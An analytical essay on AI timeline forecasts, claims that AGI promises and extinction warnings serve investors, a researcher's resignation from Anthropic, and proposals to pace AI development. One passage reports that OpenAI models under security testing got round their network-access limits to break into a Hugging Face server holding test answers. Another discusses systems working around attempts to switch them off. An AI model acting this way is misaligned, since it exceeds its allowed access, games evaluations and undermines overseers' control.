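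*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. But Fable 5.2 met an average of 82% of the requirements, 17 points more than its predecessor had a few weeks earlier. A person still has to find and fix the rest, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor, but that support will not last long if models keep improving at anything like that rate. Epoch had already dropped one chart-making task from the test because AI now did it acceptably, and Epoch partly automates that work.

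The evidence from METR and the evidence from the rejected papers are easier to reconcile than they look. Suppose, with invented figures, that engineering makes up 60% of the work of AI research and that choosing questions and judging results make up the other 40%. If AI does the engineering ten times faster and is no use for anything else, then by Amdahl's law the whole job goes about 2.2 times faster. A company could therefore double its researchers' speed with agents that never had a good idea. (Its models would improve by less than that, because progress also depends on computing power, which faster researchers do not supply.)

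In this example, even infinitely fast engineering could speed up the work only 2.5 times. To go beyond that, AI would have to make the judgements that the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues made badly. The camps disagree about how soon that will happen. Lifland noted in the discussion on Second Thoughts that some people expect skill at coding to spread to the rest of research, or at least to help researchers automate it. A reader of a post by Kwa, a METR researcher, however, reported testing more product ideas in code than before and finding good ones about as often.

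### How the forecasters moved their dates

The *AI 2027* forecasts have moved both earlier and later. The forecasters also changed which milestones they were predicting, so the rows in the table are only roughly comparable. An "automated coder" is AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it for programming. A "superhuman AI researcher" is AI so useful that a company would rather lose the best human researchers than stop using it for research.

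| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | Medians of 2028 (Kokotajlo), 2031 (Lifland) and 2031 (Larsen) |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | Medians of 2030, 2035 and 2033 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the update's authors expect it in 2027 |
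| November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually everything | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

The delay in 2025 came from events and improvements to the group's model. Early in 2026 the group graded its scenario and found that the world was moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. The speed-up of AI research was especially far behind. Kokotajlo explained on Second Thoughts that the team had overestimated how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025, so its curve started too high, although the slope looked about right. By then, revenue had exceeded the scenario's prediction.

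Coding agents then improved faster than the group expected. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their forecast dates earlier, mainly because the length of programming tasks that AI could complete was doubling about every four months. By August the group distrusted that measure, because nobody knew how long a task AI would have to complete before it could replace programmers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers, and their dates moved only slightly earlier.

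The large revision came five days after METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from METR's figures that AI alone was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, which they estimated was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has also changed his mind and now expects superintelligence by 2030, but that many people remain sceptical.

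The new forecast interprets evidence that METR had already published, so it adds no further evidence for *AI 2027*. Lifland and colleagues used several methods, most of which gave dates in 2027, but some of these methods start from METR's estimate, so an error in it would affect them all. The forecasters wrote quickly, warned that the modelling might contain errors, and assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI down by much.

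The size of the surprise is a reason for caution. In August, even the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. Suppose METR had a 60% chance of reporting such a figure if it was true and a 10% chance if it was not. Someone who fully trusted the August model should then have put the chance that it was true at only about 20%. The 60% and 10% are invented, and the group may have had good reasons to trust METR more or its own model less. Without such reasons, a result that a forecaster thought very unlikely should cast some doubt on both the measurement and the forecast.

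Outsiders cannot easily resolve that doubt. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. Both camps had asked for the public to be told quickly about AI progress, and had warned against rapid improvement in secret. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

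Two measurements in 2027 could distinguish between the camps' predictions. The first is the rate of progress at Anthropic. The bottlenecks that Narayanan and Kapoor expect are probably real if that rate levels off at about twice its old value, but probably not if it keeps accelerating. The second is a repeat of the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, which they plan to run on more papers with stronger models. If the human authors repeatedly gave their acceptance, Narayanan and Kapoor would find that much harder to explain than another high benchmark score.

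## The charge that promises of AGI and warnings of extinction serve investors

The *AI 2027* forecasters moved their dates by years within a few months. Anyone who owns part of an AI company has a financial interest in those dates. Some critics think this interest explains much of the talk about AGI and extinction. Promises of AGI and warnings of extinction both imply that the company is building the most powerful machine in history, which investors may want a share of.

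### Deep hype

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) offers the most developed theory of this kind. It describes deep hype as a long-running promise to transform civilisation at some undefined date, which makes the promise nearly impossible to check in the present. Ordinary hype is about a product and fades when the product disappoints. The maker of a new kind of insulin that fails its trial may never win investors back, whereas a company that promises AGI can change what AGI means, what it is for or when it will arrive, and keep raising money.

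Belsunces Gonçalves lists nine uncertainties that keep the promise of AGI open-ended. Four concern AGI itself, and the other five concern what it would do to the world.

| Uncertainty | What is unsettled | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | What AGI is | Researchers disagree about how general it should be |
| Application | What people would use it for | Demis Hassabis of DeepMind speaks of curing diseases and colonising the galaxy |
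| Temporal | When it will arrive | Leaders' dates range from 2026 to the 2030s |
| Value | How it would make money | OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI by $100 billion in profits |
| Governance | Who should control it | Sam Altman warned the US Senate of its dangers, while Marc Andreessen opposes regulation |
| Economic | What happens to work and prices | Altman predicts much cheaper goods, while OpenAI studies which jobs are exposed |
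| Geopolitical | Which country gains | Military analysts compare it to nuclear technology |
| Existential | Whether humanity flourishes or dies | Ben Goertzel expects people to upload their minds, while Geoffrey Hinton warns of extinction |
| Ethical | What its developers owe to others | Andreessen calls delay a form of murder, because AI could save lives |

People in the industry fill these gaps with what Belsunces Gonçalves calls sociotechnical fictions, imagined things that pass for fact because scientists and engineers describe them. On this account, promoters always present AGI as close enough to justify the next investment but too distant for anyone to hold them to the prediction. In September 2024, for example, Altman said superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, which could mean 2030 or 2038.

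But some predicted dates have barely moved. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reports that he held to almost the same date fifteen years later. "Minimal" AGI may be an easier target than what he meant in 2011, which would support Belsunces Gonçalves, but anyone will soon be able to check the prediction.

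A larger problem is that almost any statement fits the theory. According to it, predicting AGI soon creates urgency, while predicting it in the distant future avoids accountability. Calls for regulation make executives look responsible, and attacks on regulation serve the free market. If hope, fear, speed and caution all count as deep hype, the concept can't help anyone tell an exaggerated claim from an accurate one. Belsunces Gonçalves also treats AGI as a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible", despite saying earlier in the paper that experts dispute its feasibility. If AGI turns out to be feasible, much of what the paper calls fiction will have been forecasting.

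The paper also dates the 2023 pause letter to six days after Altman's Senate testimony, but the letter came out almost two months before it. The paper lists the letter among the ways the industry promotes itself, which is odd because the letter asked Altman's company to pause.

### Why venture capital rewards big promises

The financial part of the theory is stronger. Venture capital funds buy shares in young companies, most of which will fail. According to *Why Tech Hype Is Rising* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025), their business model depends on the chance that one investment will grow at least tenfold in value. Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of ten companies and wants to triple its $100 million. If seven fail and two return only what the fund paid, the last has to return $280 million, 28 times its cost. The fund's managers would therefore rather back a founder with a small chance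 of taking over an industry than one who will probably double their money, so founders learn to describe their companies as having that chance.

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, made the same point to Politico in 2023. Jacobin's *Don’t Believe the Hype — or Doom — About AI* recounts that when asked for the most overhyped technology trend, she replied that the venture capital business model itself requires hype.

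The larger a company is, the more it has to promise investors. OpenAI raised up to $40 billion in April 2025 at a $300 billion valuation. Investors hoping for ten times their money would need the company to reach $3 trillion, which very few companies have ever been worth. An improved office assistant would hardly justify that hope, but AGI might. Belsunces Gonçalves adds that some investors speculate ethically as well as financially, by backing projects that claim to protect humanity's future, which lets them present a very risky bet as a duty.

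This explains the early funding rounds better than it explains the share offerings that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing in 2026. People who buy shares on a stock exchange don't usually expect ten times their money, and by then both companies could show them large revenues. Value uncertainty, as Belsunces Gonçalves calls it, had shrunk, at least for AI short of AGI.

In November 2025 a group of scientists protested that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had repeated technology leaders' claim that AI would match human reasoning within a year. They attributed the claim to the financial needs of chief executives and pointed out that the Commission was about to approve a deregulation package. The scientists were right that an executive's forecast is poor evidence. But the forecast seems less implausible after the mathematical results of 2026, and the timing does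 not show that the forecast caused the deregulation.

### Two essays by chief executives

In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026), of Columbia University, looked more closely at how companies make AGI seem unavoidable. Barkett compared two essays from the autumn of 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Barkett used critical discourse analysis, closely reading each text for what it includes, what it leaves out and whose authority it supports. Although Altman's essay has about 1,000 words and sounds like prophecy, while Amodei's has about 10,000 and sounds like science, Barkett found the same four moves in both.

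The first is self-exemption, in which the writer rejects grandiose talk and then indulges in it. Amodei says he dislikes leaders who talk like "a prophet leading their people to salvation", then predicts a doubled human lifespan and cures for most mental illness. The second is presenting AGI as the next stage of history. Altman traces a path from the Stone Age through farming and industry to the "Intelligence Age", and sums up decades of research as "deep learning worked". His account leaves out the people who chose to fund that research and could have chosen otherwise.

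Third, both writers admit a risk and quickly return to optimism. Altman covers lost jobs in one paragraph, observing that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter. Finally, each essay makes companies like the author's own seem indispensable without advertising them. Neither discusses competitors, revenue or investors, and Amodei names Anthropic only twice, but readers can see that companies like Anthropic would have to build the future he describes.

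Rivals normally try to sound different from each other, but these two did not. Barkett therefore concludes that the companies' position pushes their leaders towards this kind of story, whatever their personalities, which is why the title includes the word "compulsory".

Two essays are too few to establish a compulsion. Both authors set out to describe the benefits of AI, so their optimism isn't surprising. The head of a vaccine company or a climate charity might make the same four moves. Barkett admits that no comparable company provides a test case and calls that absence "informative", but it means that nobody has tested the claim. Barkett also acknowledges that the study leaves out how readers responded.

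As a remedy, Barkett proposes creating settings where companies have to argue as businesses with interests of their own. A share offering does part of this, because American law requires a company selling shares to the public to disclose its finances and the main risks to its business. But these disclosures are for the benefit of investors, and Barkett is more concerned about people who will live with the technology without having a say in it.

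### Coxon's resignation

The argument shifted from promises to warnings on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years working on the first stage of model training, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In a post on X, he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

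Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it was under, but he did not call it fake (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they expected a competitor to go faster if they stopped. He thought private companies should not be making the decision to continue alone.

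Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. The next day Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable".

In June the computer scientist Cal Newport had already accused AI companies of "doom trolling" in *Dear AI Companies*. He imagined Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, and that it could do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers existed. In *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’* (2026), the technology journalist Brian Merchant calls the practice "doom marketing", by which he means using such warnings to impress investors, customers and governments with the power of a product.

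Richard Seymour, who writes books about politics, made the charge in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), borrowing Vinsel's word "criti-hype". The summary above the essay says that insiders who warn of extinction really mean that their own work is "maximally important" and needs unprecedented investment. Seymour is more careful in the essay itself, where he writes that he does not doubt the good faith of Coxon and Hubinger. When the website Africa Is a Country reprinted the essay two days later as *The extinction pitch* (2026), the new summary left out investment and said only that the warnings distract from present harm.

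Philip Ball argues in Prospect that the industry itself imposed the story of extinction on the public. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he criticises journalists for hardly asking where the claims came from and for assuming that people who make a technology must know best. He quotes Emily Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed" in the news.

They have a point about expertise. Somebody who trains language models knows a lot about how they behave, but may know little about laboratories that handle viruses or how governments respond to emergencies, and a forecast of extinction needs both kinds of knowledge. Ball's history fits his thesis less well. The industry may have made the warning famous, but he names Nick Bostrom, Stephen Hawking, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares as earlier sources, and none of them was selling AI.

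Belsunces Gonçalves works in or close to STS, and Barkett applies its concepts. Seymour, Ball, Merchant, Newport and Bender all come from outside the field. Like STS scholars, they ask who benefits from a story about the future, but the claim that the industry imposed this story is stronger than the claims usually made in the sociology of expectations.

The political left was also divided. Earlier that month, Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) treated AI as a major threat to jobs and security. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in The Nation two days before Seymour's essay, Futrelle (2026) told readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation.

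### Goals and the Hugging Face break-in

Seymour also disputes the warning itself, arguing that a language model has no more inner goals than a thermostat. He says researchers describe a regular pattern in its output as a "goal", then forget that this is only a description and treat the goal as a cause that can produce further goals, such as avoiding being switched off.

The argument for existential risk requires only a pattern of behavior. A chess program protects its king whether or not we say that it wants to. If a system is trained to finish tasks and reliably works around whatever stops it, the person trying to switch it off has the same problem whether or not we say that it wants to keep running. Seymour would have to show that training does not produce such patterns, or that they stay harmless as systems become more capable.

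His main example is a break-in that summer at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws and had relaxed some of their usual refusals. The models inferred that a Hugging Face server held the answers to the test, got round the limits on their network access and broke in. Seymour and Newport both say nothing went rogue, because such systems are built to hack. Seymour blames OpenAI for sloppy controls in its competition with Anthropic, and suspects the company didn't mind the publicity.

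Sloppiness, perhaps caused by competition, is a plausible explanation. But OpenAI had restricted the models' network access, and the models got past the restriction to attack a target they had found themselves. People who worry about losing control of AI have this kind of behaviour in mind. The incident can be both a management failure and a small example of what Coxon was warning about.

### What the marketing charge predicts

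If insiders issue warnings to raise the value of their companies, the warnings should come from people who would profit. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. He still owned shares in OpenAI, so he could in theory gain from excitement about the whole industry. Suppose, using invented figures, that he gave up Anthropic shares worth $1 million and kept OpenAI shares worth $2 million. His warning would have had to raise OpenAI's value by 50% for him to break even. He may have wanted the attention he got, but the charge is that insiders issue warnings for financial gain.

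As a sales pitch for Anthropic, a warning that AI is extremely dangerous should also say that the company can be trusted with it. But Coxon said that neither company was acting responsibly, and Hubinger said of Anthropic, his employer, that "we do not yet have a plan". Seymour describes such statements as officially sanctioned, while Stanciuc calls Hubinger's unprompted. Even if Anthropic approved Hubinger's statement, it was a strange one to approve shortly before selling shares.

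The imaginary announcement in Newport's comparison with Ford is absurd because it would ruin truck sales. For a similar announcement to sell AI, as the charge implies, buyers must see the danger as proof of power and not as a defect. Some investors and generals may think that way, but a hospital choosing software probably doesn't.

The timing fits the charge better, because both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. The Business Index's *Why an Anthropic Researcher's Exit Could Rattle AI's $2 Trillion Bet* (2026) reported that in the week Coxon left, Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion. But the newsletter, which is written for investors, treated the resignation as a threat to the offering.

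Seymour could set aside motive and argue that the warnings raise valuations whatever the speakers intend. His evidence is that apocalyptic claims "haven't hurt" valuations, since Anthropic was worth about $965 billion. That is equally consistent with the warnings having no effect, or with their doing some harm that rapidly growing revenue outweighed. Once a company's shares trade publicly, researchers could compare price movements after prominent warnings with those on ordinary days. If warnings attract investors, the price should tend to rise after them.

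The political effects of the warnings already look mixed for the companies. After Coxon resigned, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Merchant, who does not believe that AI will kill everyone, thinks the warnings may strengthen public opposition to the industry. He suggests they spread further than similar warnings in 2023 because the companies had become much richer, people had seen more of AI's harms, and many stories about models misbehaving had appeared in 2026.

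### How a sincere fear can help a company

Seymour's best argument concerns a sincere belief, familiar from the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, that if careful people don't build AI, less careful people will. For people who believe this, he writes, "the risk is the justification". Stanciuc calls the same situation a trap. Coxon told Mills that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" inside Anthropic about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead.

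Such reasoning can go wrong even if everybody is honest. Suppose a careful company thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe if it builds superintelligence first and a 20% chance if its rival does. It joins the race to lower the risk. But suppose its entry makes both companies hurry, so the chances rise to 15% and 30%, and each is equally likely to win. The overall risk is now 22.5%, compared with 20% if the careful company had stayed out, and investors have paid for two companies instead of one. These figures are invented, and with others the careful company would have been right to join. The example shows only that a sincere fear can both serve investors and increase the danger.

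This version of the charge is close to the sociology of expectations, because it concerns a belief's effects rather than the believer's honesty. It is also most worrying if the danger is real.

### Pacing proposals and "regulatory capture"

In July 2026, before Coxon resigned, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter is moderate evidence of the signers' sincerity. Many people in the industry are paid partly in shares, so a real slowdown could cost them money. But the letter asked for the means to slow down, not for an immediate stop, so signing it was a smaller sacrifice than giving up shares.

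Amodei called for a slowdown in September, with support from Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, he proposed binding rules for the leading laboratories:

- mandatory risk assessments and testing by outsiders
- evaluators working inside the laboratories
- government power to block risky training
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one

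He opposes a general pause. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term describes an industry getting rules written for its own benefit, often to keep out competitors.

Sacks's reading is plausible for some of the rules. A risk assessment that costs $20 million would take 0.1% of the annual revenue of a company that earns $20 billion, but 20% for one that earns $100 million. The larger company could therefore support a rule that its smaller rival could not afford. The effect would depend largely on which companies the law covered, and Amodei's proposals are aimed at the leading ones.

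The other rules are harder to explain as capture. A government with the power to block training runs can block Anthropic's too. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best, so a 90-day wait could erase much of a leading company's advantage over foreign rivals that did not have to wait. If every company had to wait, the rule could instead keep the leaders ahead. An opponent who suspects capture should therefore check which companies would have to wait, and could propose exempting small ones instead of rejecting the whole plan.

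The proposals also only partly fit Barkett's account. If a law lets a government stop a training run, then building the next model is a choice, which conflicts with the idea that AGI is simply the next stage of history. But Amodei opposes a general pause, so companies like his would still build the technology, which is consistent with the indispensability Barkett found in the earlier essay.

Seymour and Sacks hold opposite political positions, but both infer a warning's purpose from who would gain from it. If fear of extinction reliably benefited AI investors, we would expect more of them to spread it. Sacks and Andreessen, two of the best-known investors, instead argue against people who warn of extinction.

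Calling for a law is still much easier than obeying one. After their models broke into real systems that summer, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their evaluations while they improved the safeguards. Neither has shown that it would stop training a more capable model while its rivals carried on. An executive who expects Congress to do nothing can safely ask for strict rules. Lobbying for the details of a law, then obeying them, would therefore be better evidence of sincerity than an essay.

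### When the product works

Blix and Glimmer are on the critics' side, but they object to the marketing charge. They argue that "declaring AI doomerism advertising" makes the same mistake as calling AI a bubble, a con or snake oil. One example of what they have in mind is *The AI Con* (2025) by Bender and Alex Hanna, which is excerpted in Live Science's *'Foolhardy at best, and deceptive and dangerous at worst'*. Blix and Glimmer do agree with Bender and Hanna that much talk of automation is a form of advertising.

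Calling a product hype means saying that it can't do what the seller claims. Blix and Glimmer think this criticism directs attention to a technical question, when the harm comes from what powerful people use AI for. A surveillance tool that flags the wrong people can still frighten everybody into silence, perhaps more effectively than an accurate one, because nobody knows who will be flagged next.

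Blix and Glimmer's main economic example is wages. Advertisements for AI workers are aimed at employers and investors, but employees hear them as a threat. Suppose a translator charges $100 for a document. A client could get a rougher version for $30 by having someone tidy up an AI translation. If the client thinks the translator's better work is worth $40 more, the translator can now charge at most $70. That is a pay cut of at least 30%, even though the AI is worse than the translator and this client may never use it. Blix and Glimmer compare this with fast fashion and cheap furniture, which took over much of the market without being as good as what they replaced. They expect similar changes in jobs from coding to therapy, where one licensed therapist might have to supervise ten chat windows at once.

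The essay gives no wage data, so its argument about wages is a prediction. Blix and Glimmer also underestimate the technology when they call the models inherently incapable of distinguishing truth from nonsense. Many proofs that AI produced in 2026 passed a mechanical check. But better models would strengthen their argument about wages. If the AI translation became good enough that the client would pay only $10 more for the translator's, the most the translator could charge would fall to $40.

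They go too far in saying that exposing hype does little for workers. If the client wrongly believed that the AI version was nearly as good, the translator could ask for more by showing its errors. A union that can prove a tool doesn't work has a better chance of resisting pay cuts justified by it. If the tool works, the union needs other means, such as a contract that limits how the employer may use it.
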